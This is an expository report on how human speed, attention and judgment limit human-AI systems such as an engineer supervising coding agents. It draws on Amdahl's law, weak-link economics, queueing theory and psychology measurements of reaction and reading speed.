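# Human speed, attention and judgment as the bottleneck in human-AI systems

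## What a human-AI composite is and how its human part could limit it

A human-AI composite consists of a person and one or more AI systems that together do a job neither would do in the same way alone. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans with a detection program and a lawyer who edits contracts that a language model drafts. In many composites, the AI works much faster than the person, and on some tasks more accurately, but it has no goal until the person supplies one. The person may therefore set the pace and error rate of the whole system.

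In software development, for example, an engineer at an online shop picks the changes that matter from a list and hands each one to a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs tests without an instruction for each step. Several agents run at once. One asks for permission before it deletes a database table. Another stops to ask whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount, an example taken from Wang, Liu and Wang's *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026). When an agent finishes, it submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shop's shared code, and the engineer reads it before accepting the change.

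Usage data show a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to analyse about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions. The agent took around ten actions for each prompt from a person.

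Running several agents at once is less typical. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, about 67% of people using OpenAI's coding agent Codex through an organisation's account never had two agents working at the same time. Inside OpenAI, nearly 29% ran five or more at once at some point that week. The engineer in the example is more like the staff of an AI company than like most of its customers.

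### Four roles and two positions

The engineer holds four roles. As planner, she decides what the agents build and in what order. As approver, she decides whether to allow single actions, such as the request to delete the table. As reviewer, she reads the finished pull requests, and as monitor, she watches the agents at work and can stop one that goes wrong. All four roles take time from the same working day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users of current agent products are expected to pursue their own goals and oversee the system at the same time. A company could still drop one of the four roles and keep the rest.

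A human is in the loop when the system waits for their decision before acting, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. Writers on AI use both phrases loosely, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no output, the person is a gate and therefore in the loop. If it produces output anyway but the person could have prevented or changed it, they are a switch and therefore on the loop. A well-known scale of automation levels places "the computer acts if the human approves" one step below "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", which suggests only a small increase in the machine's authority. For Baum and Laux, the human's role changes in kind between those two steps.

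By this test the engineer is a gate when she plans, because no agent starts without a task, and when she approves single actions. She is a switch when she monitors. As a reviewer, she is a gate if every change waits for her approval. If changes go live at once and she reads them on Friday, she can only influence what happens next. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous oversight, as opposed to synchronous oversight, in which someone watches live. They also describe anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets limits beforehand. Their example is a self-driving car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to intervene but whose sensitivity a person can adjust. The engineer could similarly set limits by listing commands that no agent may run.

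When the engineer goes to lunch, work that needs approval stops, and everything else continues unwatched. Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop therefore reduces the output lost to slow approvals, but it may well raise the error rate, because mistakes get through when the person is slow to intervene.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff: control in the loop is the strongest and slowest, and decays into rubber-stamping under high volume, while control on the loop preserves efficiency but relies on vigilance that fades. Some coding agents do ask for approval of each action, so the paper goes too far in calling this impossible when an agent plans and acts across a long task. But users may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of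 how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, about a quarter of survey respondents described their attention as limited or declining over time. When an engineer approves requests without reading them, the agent still has to wait for each approval, even though the approval no longer provides a check.

### Speed, attention and judgment

People who call the human a bottleneck may mean any of three limits: how long one decision takes (speed), how many things one person can follow at once (attention), or how often the decision is wrong (judgment). Any one of these can hold back the engineer's composite even if the other two do not.

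Suppose first that she runs a single agent. It writes a change in four minutes, and she takes twenty to read it. She reads carefully and misses nothing, so only her speed limits the system, and the agent is idle most of the time. These proportions are realistic. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40.

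Suppose she now has eight agents whose questions take ten seconds each, and she answers every one correctly. Answering takes up almost none of her day. But the questions appear in eight windows, and the agent that asked about the discounts has been waiting since ten o'clock because she was looking at another agent's window. Here the limit is her attention. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run agents in parallel, most often three at a time, and found that errors and requests for clarification were the signals these developers most reliably missed.

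Wang and colleagues model this kind of problem mathematically. Several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can ask her, search old records for the answer, or do work that does not depend on it. The model assumes that every human answer is correct, so the person's judgment is not a limit. Even so, no rule that treats each agent separately is optimal, because every question the person takes up delays the others. A policy that estimated how much pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18 to 31% on average against three standard rules for when to ask. The savings came from the agents making better use of the simulated person, who was no quicker under this policy.

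Speed and attention are related. Robotics researchers estimate "fan-out", the number of robots one person can control, by dividing the time a robot runs unaided by the time it needs from its operator. If an agent works for twenty minutes and then needs four minutes of the engineer's time, she can manage about five agents. She could manage more if she made decisions faster or if the agents ran longer on their own. This rule of thumb leaves out the effort of noticing which agent needs help and remembering what each task was about. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts experiments with simulated robots in which the returns diminished after about eight robots.

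A person's judgment can fail even when they have enough time and attention. Suppose the engineer is running two agents, follows the work of both, and answers their questions immediately. When one asks whether customers may combine discounts, she wrongly says yes. The agent implements her rule correctly and all the tests pass, but the shop sells at a loss for a weekend. A faster answer would only have started the loss sooner.

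Some experimental evidence suggests that relieving one limit can leave others in place. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a tool that planned parallel work, logged each agent's activity and showed on a dashboard which agent needed help. With the tool, the developers completed 63% more tickets (small, specified coding tasks) per minute and supervised about one more agent at peak. Neither their sense of control nor their perceived success in redirecting an agent improved significantly. The study was small, with twenty minutes of coding in each condition, and it left out code review, so it shows that the tool relieved the limit on attention but provides little evidence about judgment.

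In practice, a person under pressure gains speed by checking less carefully. The engineer can clear forty waiting pull requests in ten minutes if she approves them unread. Mistakes then go through, helped by automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people can review, and warns that this can begin long before any failure is visible. A short queue is therefore weak evidence of sufficient review capacity, the amount of output people can check properly in a given time.

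Figures on waiting time are ambiguous for a related reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for human input. An agent may wait because the decision is hard, because the employee is busy with another agent, or because nobody has noticed the question. The percentage does not separate these causes, which need different remedies.

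### Three claims and what would count as evidence

The speed claim is that the human limits how fast the composite works and how much it produces. The claim would gain support if finished work stayed nearly flat and unread pull requests piled up as agents became faster or more numerous. Stronger support would come from a case in which adding a reviewer raised output but adding an agent did not. The claim would lose support if the same people, working the same hours, kept finishing more work of the same quality as their agents improved. Quality has to stay the same because a team can always raise its throughput by skipping review.

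The number of human decisions does not by itself determine how much work gets done, because one decision can cover a little or a lot. In Anthropic's data, a novice's prompt led to about five agent actions and an expert's to about twelve. "Bottleneck" can also mean something weaker than a cap. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calls human attention the bottleneck for agent output at the company, where agents' working hours outnumbered employees' six to one by August. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Yet the study also found that the company was producing more code per person, so limited attention seems to be slowing further gains in output without stopping them.

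The accuracy claim holds that the human caps how often the composite is right. Testing it takes two comparisons, which researchers often run together. Augmentation means that the composite does better than the person alone. Synergy means that it does better than the better of its two parts alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) writes the conditions as probabilities. Let X be the correct answer, H the person's own answer, A the AI's answer and F the final answer of the pair. Augmentation of the human then requires

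Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X),

and synergy requires in addition that

Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

Suppose the engineer alone judged 80 of 100 pull requests correctly, an AI checker alone judged 90, and the two together judged 86. This would be augmentation without synergy, because the pair would do better than the engineer alone but worse than the checker alone.

Experiments show that pattern on average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Composites scored 0.53 standardised units higher than people working alone and 0.35 lower than the better of the human or the AI alone, where one unit is the spread of the scores. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same researchers, found differences in the same directions with mostly older kinds of AI.

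These averages count against the strong form of the accuracy claim, on which a composite can be no better than its human. They are consistent with a weaker form, on which the human holds the composite below what the AI would achieve alone, but they do not establish it. In some experiments the person outperformed the AI, and the AI made the composite worse than the person alone. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had measured the AI alone. Evidence for the weaker form has to show that composites do worse than the AI alone on the same task because people overrule correct outputs or accept wrong ones that the AI would not have produced by itself. Reliable synergy would refute the weaker form, as would evidence that adding a human leaves a strong AI's accuracy unchanged. Planning needs a separate test, since an engineer who is worse than a machine at spotting bugs may still be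 better at choosing what to build.

The removal claim is that once AI can plan well enough, competition pushes organisations to take the person out, because a rival without the human delay would win. Evidence for it would be companies handing the planning itself to AI, doing so earlier where competition is fiercer, and gaining ground on those that held back. It would count against the claim if people kept the planner's role in competitive markets where AI plans equally well, perhaps because the law or a customer insists on someone answerable. The claim would also be weaker if human-AI composites stayed more accurate than AI alone, since a company that removed its people would then lose accuracy.

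Many changes that seem to remove the human do so only partly. If a software shop lets agents run commands without permission while its engineer still chooses every feature, it has removed the human approver but kept the human planner. People can also lose influence without pressure from competitors. Even at a monopoly, an engineer could stop reading pull requests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of agents erodes the attention and skill that oversight requires, so an overseer may keep approving plans she has not meaningfully reviewed.

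## Models of how one slow stage limits the whole system

If part of a job stays at human pace, the whole job takes at least as long as that part, however fast a machine does the rest. The claim that human speed limits human-AI systems rests on this arithmetic, which is older than modern AI. How much the human part limits the system depends on what people can change once the machine speeds up, and models differ mainly on that point.

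### Amdahl's law

Suppose that adding gift cards to the online shop used to take the engineer ten hours: one hour to decide how the cards should work and to check the result, and nine to write and test the code. An agent now does the nine hours' work. Let h be the share of the original time that stays human, and s the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. If the job originally took one unit of time, it now takes h + (1 − h)/s, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

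speedup = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

With h = 0.1 and s = 100, the agent's nine hours shrink to about five minutes, and the speedup is about 9.2. An agent that finished instantly would raise the speedup only to 10. The engineer's hour makes up 92% of the remaining time, so doubling the agent's speed again would raise the speedup only to 9.6. Doubling the engineer's speed instead would raise it to about 17.

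Amdahl (1967), the IBM computer designer after whom the formula is named, argued against building fast computers out of many parallel processors. About 40% of executed instructions were data-management "housekeeping", which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve this share but could hardly cut it to a third, and concluded that throughput could rise at most five- to sevenfold. Later writers supplied the algebra, as his paper contains no equations. He argued that high parallel speed is worthwhile only if sequential speed improves by nearly as much. In a human-AI system, that means speeding up the person as well as the agent.

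Amdahl's law overestimates the speedup from groups of AI agents because it leaves out the overhead of coordination. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds an efficiency factor for these groups, which coordinate in natural language and so misunderstand one another more often than processors do. If agents can take on 80% of a job and work together at 80% efficiency, five of them give a speedup of 2.5, compared with 2.8 under Amdahl's law. The maximum speedup is still 5, but the group needs more agents to get near it.

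### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that the human and the machine each do a fixed part of the job. In practice one can sometimes stand in for the other: a well-tested change may need less reading. Economists allow for this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Write A for the AI's output, H for the human input, Y for what the two produce together and a for the weight on the AI's part:

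Y = [aA^ρ + (1 − a)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is 1 or more, enough AI output can make up for any shortage of human effort. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ approaches zero as A grows and Y levels off at (1 − a)^(1/ρ) times H. As σ falls towards zero, Y approaches the smaller of the two inputs. Amdahl's law is the special case with σ = 0.5, a = 1 − h, A = s and H = 1.

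In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate σ at 0.25 for software, which makes ρ equal to −3. If a is 0.5 and A and H both start at 1, Y also starts at 1. Unlimited AI output then raises Y to 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, a gain of 26%. Doubling the AI's output raises Y by 21%, about four-fifths of that gain.

The loss compounds when work passes through several stages. If the extra code goes to a reviewer whose own effort has not changed, the output of that stage is (0.5 × 1.26^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3), which is 0.75^(−1/3), or 1.10. If the reviewed changes then go to someone who prepares releases, the same calculation gives 0.875^(−1/3), so even an infinite supply of code produces less than 5% more software. A tool that helped with the release would avoid the earlier losses, and Demirer and colleagues prove that the same improvement is worth more the closer it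 is to the final product.

These percentages depend on the assumptions. With a weight of 0.9 on the AI's part, unlimited AI output would raise the first stage by 115%. The calculation also holds human effort fixed at every stage. Demirer and colleagues do the same to keep the algebra tractable, although they expect developers to shift their effort in practice. That shift can matter more than the AI's output does. If the engineer used to split her day evenly between writing and reviewing code, she can review all day once agents take over the writing. H then doubles, and Y rises to 2.52 instead of stopping at 1.26.

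### From the space shuttle to AI

The weak-link idea began in development economics with Kremer's (1993) *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, producing a good requires n tasks, and q is the share of the good's value that remains after a worker performs a task. Expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. Ten tasks at 0.95 each leave about 60% of the value. If an AI performed nine of them perfectly and a person did the tenth at 0.95, the good would keep 95% of its value, and the person's error rate would prevent it from keeping more.

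This makes Kremer's model the closest of the weak-link family to the accuracy claim. Quantity also cannot replace quality in the model. Two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one, and a thousand extra agents would not make up for a reviewer who approves the wrong change. Kremer added a version in which tasks are done in sequence and workers discard defective items along the way. In that version, the most skilled people belong at the end, because a late mistake ruins more finished work. His example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands after assistants had prepared the canvas and most of the figure.

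For a composite, that would be a reason to put the best people into review, but only if each stage notices its own failures. The engineer made the mistake about combining discounts at the start, and no later test caught it. A planner's error of this kind does as much harm as a reviewer's.

*Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2010) replaced Kremer's extreme case with the adjustable formula above. Jones wanted to explain why income per person in the richest countries was more than fifty times that in the poorest. A sock factory with good machines but no reliable electricity produces few socks. In the formula, σ determines how much that one failure reduces output.

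Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, then applied the formula to AI, which they treat as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. Machines take over more tasks, but growth still depends on tasks that are essential and hard to improve. As automated goods become cheap, spending moves towards the work people still do, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. In one of their scenarios, the share of automated tasks approaches 100%, but workers earn about two-thirds of national income. Their model also includes the shift of effort described above, with each remaining task receiving more labour as fewer tasks are left for people.

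In a preliminary study, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this type to American data and used it to project growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026) gives an example of such a link in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person, called a planner in this report, must still decide which matrix to invert.

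The main objection is that σ can change. Coey (2025) points out that when an input is slow and expensive, everyone has a strong incentive to find a substitute. Automated tests and AI code checkers can substitute for a reviewer's time, and companies have more reason to build them as the review queue grows. On this view, an elasticity of 0.25 describes how software teams currently work and doesn't limit them permanently. Jones and Tonetti also let machines take over tasks as automation gets cheaper, so they agree with Coey on the direction of change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to different views of how much the weak links limit growth. That depends on which tasks resist automation and for how long, which the formula takes as an input.

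### Queues

Amdahl's law and the weak-link formula both use averages and leave out waiting time. Real pull requests arrive in bunches, and a reviewer who has nothing to read on Monday cannot save the spare time for Thursday. Queueing theory shows how much delay this causes even when the reviewer is fast enough on average.

Let λ be the average number of items that arrive per day and μ the number that the reviewer can check. Assume that items arrive at random and that checking times vary in the standard (exponential) way. A new item then finds on average L items in the system, waits for each of them, and takes its own turn, so its mean time in the system is W = (L + 1)/μ. In a stable queue the average number present equals the arrival rate times the average stay, L = λW, a relation known as Little's law. Substituting it gives

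W = 1/(μ − λ).

If a reviewer can check 10 items a day and 8 arrive, each item therefore takes half a day on average, including waiting, and about four items are in the system at any time. At 9.5 arrivals a day, an item takes two days and nineteen are in the system. At 12, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing by two items a day. After twenty working days the reviewer has forty unread items, or four days' reading. A team that runs its reviewer at 95% of capacity instead of 80% gets less than a fifth more output, but each item takes four times as long.

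*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula in which the wait also depends on how much checking times vary. This matters for AI output because most of it needs only a short review, but some of it later needs a long repair. Suppose a change takes exactly an hour by hand. With AI, it takes 18 minutes to review, but one change in twenty passes review with a fault that takes eight hours to fix. The average human time per change falls from 60 minutes to 42. Yet if a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a mean wait of about 80 minutes before anyone starts on it, up from 30, because the occasional eight-hour repair delays the tasks behind it.

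The same AI would help a team that was close to overload. If tasks arrived about every 63 minutes, the wait would be nine and a half hours by hand and five hours with AI, because the saving in average time would outweigh the added unpredictability. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can relieve a team already past its capacity only if review plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the job by hand, and a large enough share of the tasks goes through the AI. Neither condition depends on how long the AI takes to generate a draft.

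They also show that a busy reviewer has good reason to check less. Every minute spent on one item delays all the others, so a reviewer trying to keep total costs down opens only the riskier items and spends less time on those. A real queue at 12 arrivals a day may therefore stop growing because the reviewer has started to skim. The simple formula does not account for this because it assumes a fixed review rate, μ.

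### Larger tasks and fewer decisions

Amdahl's ceiling assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a bigger computer run bigger problems. At Sandia National Laboratories he and his colleagues had programs whose sequential share was between 0.4 and 0.8%. On 1,024 processors, Amdahl's law allows such programs a speedup of roughly 110 to 200. By letting the problems grow with the machine, the team reached between 1,016 and 1,021. If s′ is the sequential share of the time on the parallel machine and N the number of processors, the scaled speedup is

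N + (1 − N)s′.

Suppose the engineer works for 10% of the elapsed time and an agent 100 times as fast works for the other 90%. Together they do about 90 times as much as she would alone, compared with 9.2 times under Amdahl's law. The figures differ because in Amdahl's case her hour is part of a ten-hour job, and the agent finishes the rest in about five minutes and then sits idle. In Gustafson's case her hour keeps the agent busy for nine hours, on work that would have taken a person 900. Whether the human limits the combined system therefore depends on whether one hour of planning and checking can cover 900 hours of a person's work.

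A human-AI system's output per hour equals the number of decisions the person makes per hour times the work done per decision. An engineer who makes six decisions an hour, each covering twenty minutes of work, gets two hours of work done in that hour. If each decision covered ten hours of work, she would get sixty hours done without deciding any faster. A cap on human speed limits only the number of decisions per hour.

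*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a series of small decisions, some of which are novel, meaning that the agent cannot guess what the person wants. The person has to make those decisions, and must also divide up the work, check the output and correct mistakes. If each of these efforts is proportional to the size of the task, a task twice as large needs twice the human effort. Better agents then reduce the effort per unit of work, but the total still grows in proportion to the size of the task. In Liang's simulations with 30% novel decisions, a more capable agent cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision.

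Liang admits that this result follows almost directly from his assumption that each component is proportional. It is also weaker than a cap, because the model allows further improvement until the share of novel decisions sets the limit. In the simulation just described, an hour of human effort goes 2.3 times as far with the better agent. Liang also calculates how much work each check could cover in a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, it completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person must check every 22 steps. At 0.999, the interval becomes 223 steps. Liang emphasises that the number of checks still grows with the length of the task, but each tenfold cut in the error rate lets one check cover about ten times as much work.

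Liang names several conditions under which human effort would not grow in proportion to the task's size. One high-level instruction, such as "follow the rules of the old checkout," may settle hundreds of smaller decisions about a new checkout. Software may check the output, as it does for mathematical proofs and code with good tests. Or the agent may learn the person's preferences during the task, and then human effort could grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. He considers this last condition the most likely way for his model to fail.

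The planner gains most from larger tasks, because a short instruction can start a very large job. A reviewer who reads every line gains nothing from them. If a pull request becomes ten times as long and takes ten times as long to read, the reviewer makes a tenth as many decisions per hour, each covering ten times as much work, so output stays the same. To increase output, the reviewer has to read less than the whole, share the reading or hand some of it over. Each of these options depends on an assumption about errors.

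### Ways to stretch review

Sampling lets one check stand for many items. If agents produce 100 changes a day and the engineer reads ten at random, each one she reads represents ten changes. But random checks find faults only as often as faults occur. If two of the 100 changes are faulty each day, she catches about one fault every five days and misses nine in that time. Sampling works well for estimating an error rate, but relying on it for protection assumes either that faults are easy to undo or that they come in clusters, so that finding one leads her to the rest.

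Risk-based review directs the same ten readings towards suspicious items. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out how much this can achieve when a cheap screen scores K items and a person carefully checks B of them. The most that the checks can yield is approximately

I × B × (p + c√(JK/B)),

where p is the share of items worth checking, J measures how much the screen reveals about which ones they are, I is the information gained from a successful check, and c is a constant no larger than about 0.59. With random selection only the p term remains. The square root means that a weak screen can help a good deal, but also that screening four times as many items at most doubles its contribution. And the growth is that fast only if some items score far above the others. If the scores bunch together, as in a bell curve, scoring more items adds only logarithmically.

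The analysis assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen. For the engineer, a more common danger is a faulty change that looks well made. The change that let customers combine discounts was short, well written and fully tested, so a risk score would probably have put it near the bottom of the list.

Hiring a second reviewer raises the number of decisions per hour. Two people who each check 10 items a day and share one queue can handle the 12 daily arrivals that overwhelmed one reviewer, and each item takes about 0.16 days on average, including the wait. This assumes that each fault is visible within a single item. If one reviewer approves a new coupon and the other a new loyalty discount, each change may be correct while the pair loses money. Reviewers can guard against this by talking to each other, but that leaves less time for reading. In Liang's model of teams, this need to coordinate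 makes the best team size smaller as agents improve. Adding people finishes work sooner but does not reduce the total human effort per task.

Delegated review, in which a second AI checks the first and the person sees only what it flags, could raise the amount of work completed per human decision much further. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes are faulty and the checker catches 90% of faults. If the checker is equally likely to miss any fault, 0.5% of all changes are faulty and get through. But if the two systems tend to miss the same faults, because they had similar training or received the same mistaken instruction, that figure could approach 5%. The share that gets through therefore depends on how much the two systems' errors overlap, which the checker's average detection rate does not measure.

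In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) rejects this solution for fields where a person must answer for the result. An AI checker can also be wrong, so someone must check it, and a person who relies on an unchecked one is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. This argument is weaker where some faults are tolerable, because the engineer can test the checker by reading a random sample of the changes it passed. If she finds no faults in 300 changes, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, and the effort is much the same whether the checker has passed three thousand changes or three million. But a fault rate of up to 1% could still mean nearly 30,000 faulty changes in three million. Naito's argument therefore holds where a single failure may be disastrous, because the absolute number of failures matters there and a sample small enough to read cannot rule out rare ones.

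### Limiting what comes in

If nothing stretches review far enough, an institution can reduce the amount of work that reaches its reviewers. Naito proposes this for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit and AI has made submissions cheap to write. Let V be the number of submissions in a period, L the time needed to review one properly and C the reviewers' available time. Review can be genuine only if

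V × L ≤ C.

Naito argues against simply hiring more people because load can grow by a percentage each year, while a workforce usually grows by a roughly constant number of people. If load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by only 11.4. Slowing the growth in load delays it far longer. Naito's conclusion would not follow if capacity could grow at the same percentage rate as load, as it might if AI did some of the checking, so his proposal depends on his objection to delegating review to AI.

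The scheme caps reviewers' hours, for instance at 100 a week for an office, and requires them to review each item in full. Submissions of ordinary size within a personal allowance go straight into the queue. A simple count of features such as pages, claims and references identifies unusually large ones, so nobody has to judge their content at this stage. A person with a verified identity has to wait before each large submission, or each one beyond the allowance, enters the queue. Naito chose waiting over fees because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other applicants. arXiv, the preprint server, introduced a cruder limit in 2026, restricting each submitter to two submissions a month.

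The limit protects the quality of review but reduces access. It keeps reviewers from working beyond their hours, but the backlog still grows if more work enters the queue than they can finish, and by Little's law the delay grows with it. As demand grows, the institution can keep the backlog bounded only by admitting a smaller share of what people want to submit. If capacity is fixed and demand grows 30% a year, an office that can review everything today would admit about 7% after ten years. Naito describes the design as a way to delay overload. In his simulations, it did so by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone, but most runs lost that advantage if the effect on load wore off within about six years. He assumed the ranges for these simulations rather than estimating them from data.

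An online shop can limit inflow more easily because it decides how many agents to run. If its reviewer can check 10 changes a day and the agents could produce 40, the shop can start 8 a day, and each will be checked in half a day on average. The shop gives up 32 changes a day that would have cost very little to produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies in this position will face growing pressure to release work unchecked as automation becomes cheaper and expert checking more expensive.

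## Laboratory measurements of human speed and attention

Applying the queueing formula to a real reviewer requires a value for μ, the number of items a person can check in a day. Psychologists have measured the components of such a rate for more than a century, mostly with tasks that last seconds. The relevant figure depends on the person's task in the human-AI system. Pressing a button takes about a fifth of a second, while reading a 10,000-word report takes about 40 minutes.

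### Reactions and choices

The quickest useful response is a button press to an expected signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured how long this takes in 1,469 New Zealand adults aged 18 to 65. A bull's-eye appeared on a screen at irregular intervals of one to two seconds, and participants clicked a mouse as soon as they saw it, 120 times each. The mean reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delays of the screen and mouse. Each year of age added about half a millisecond. Earlier large studies reported means between 233 and nearly 400 milliseconds, partly because ordinary computer equipment can add as much as 100 milliseconds of delay.

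A reaction time of a fifth of a second makes no practical difference when the engineer at the online shop reads a pull request, but it matters when she monitors an agent. If the agent deletes a database table in 50 milliseconds, it has finished before anyone watching could press a stop button.

Choosing between responses takes longer. Hick (1952) had people press the key that matched whichever of several lamps lit up, and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Hick's law is usually written as

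RT = a + b log₂(n + 1),

where n is the number of equally likely signals, a is the time for seeing and moving, and b is the time for each bit of uncertainty (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a review of human information rates, put choice-reaction experiments at about 5 bits a second, which makes b roughly 0.2 seconds. Going from three possible signals to seven therefore adds a fifth of a second, and so does going from seven to fifteen.

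Hick's law describes people who are new to the task. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that some researchers found the number of choices did not affect how quickly well-trained participants responded. Hick's explanation is also disputed. He treated the person as a communication channel with a fixed capacity. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes the psychologist Laming's objection that these experiments send one signal at a time, which leaves no room for the coding on which Shannon's theory of channel capacity depends.

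### Two decisions close together

When two signals arrive in quick succession and each needs its own response, the second response is delayed. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. In the standard experiment, which *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* describes, people perform two simple choice tasks while the experimenter varies the gap between the signals. Shortening the gap usually leaves the first response unchanged and slows the second.

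People respond late to the second of two signals when it closely follows the first. The traditional explanation, given in *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, is that people can see two signals and make two movements largely in parallel but can select only one response at a time. Suppose seeing a signal takes 100 milliseconds, selecting a response 200 and moving 100. If the second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first, the person has seen it by 150 milliseconds but is still selecting the first response until 300, so the second response is 150 milliseconds late. The delay falls to 50 milliseconds when the gap is 150, and there is no delay when the gap is 200 or more. *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* explains that the "single channel hypothesis" predicts this pattern, in which each millisecond taken off a gap under 200 adds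 a millisecond to the delay.

Some researchers think people choose to work serially and could do otherwise. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* contrasts this view with the structural one. *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* describes another account, in which the two decisions proceed together but share a limited capacity, so each takes longer. On any of these accounts, the engineer gains little by taking two agents' questions at once, which supports the assumption in queueing models that one person serves one item at a time. The delay itself is trivial when a question takes ten seconds to answer.

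It is harder to establish whether longer thought is equally serial. Zheng and Meister point to chess, where even grandmasters consider moves one after another, although they would benefit greatly from examining several lines of play at once.

### Reading speed

A reviewer spends far more time reading than reacting. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, lower than the commonly used figures. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to a summary by Education Progress. At the average speed, a reviewer would read about 114,000 words in an eight-hour day without a break.

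Brysbaert found no evidence that readers can speed up at will. They either read at roughly their normal rate or scan the text. The summary by Education Progress also gives a laboratory maximum of about 800 words a minute. Someone who approves a 10,000-word report ten minutes after opening it would have had to read 1,000 words a minute, so she almost certainly scanned it.

*A Lingering Question Addressed* compared silent reading with listening and found that the reading rate and the most efficient listening rate were very similar. This suggests that reading speed is limited by how fast people understand language rather than how fast they move their eyes. An agent that reads its report aloud may therefore save the engineer little time.

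These figures are for prose. Readers have to trace code as well as read it. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person can get through 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, so a 1,000-line change would take 25 to 50 minutes.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister tried to measure all such performances on one scale. They count the different outcomes a person could produce in a given time and express the result in bits. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The force of each keystroke doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

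The same method works for tasks with little movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds reached 18 bits a second. The rates in the review range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, while the senses take in roughly a billion.

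These estimates depend partly on how much the listener or reader can predict. The review lists speech at 39 bits a second, but *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) got 13 for English conversation after using a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from the words before it. Applying the typing calculation to Brysbaert's reading speed of 238 words a minute gives about 20 bits a second, below the review's 28 to 45. Such corrections change the estimates by a factor of two or three but not their order of magnitude.

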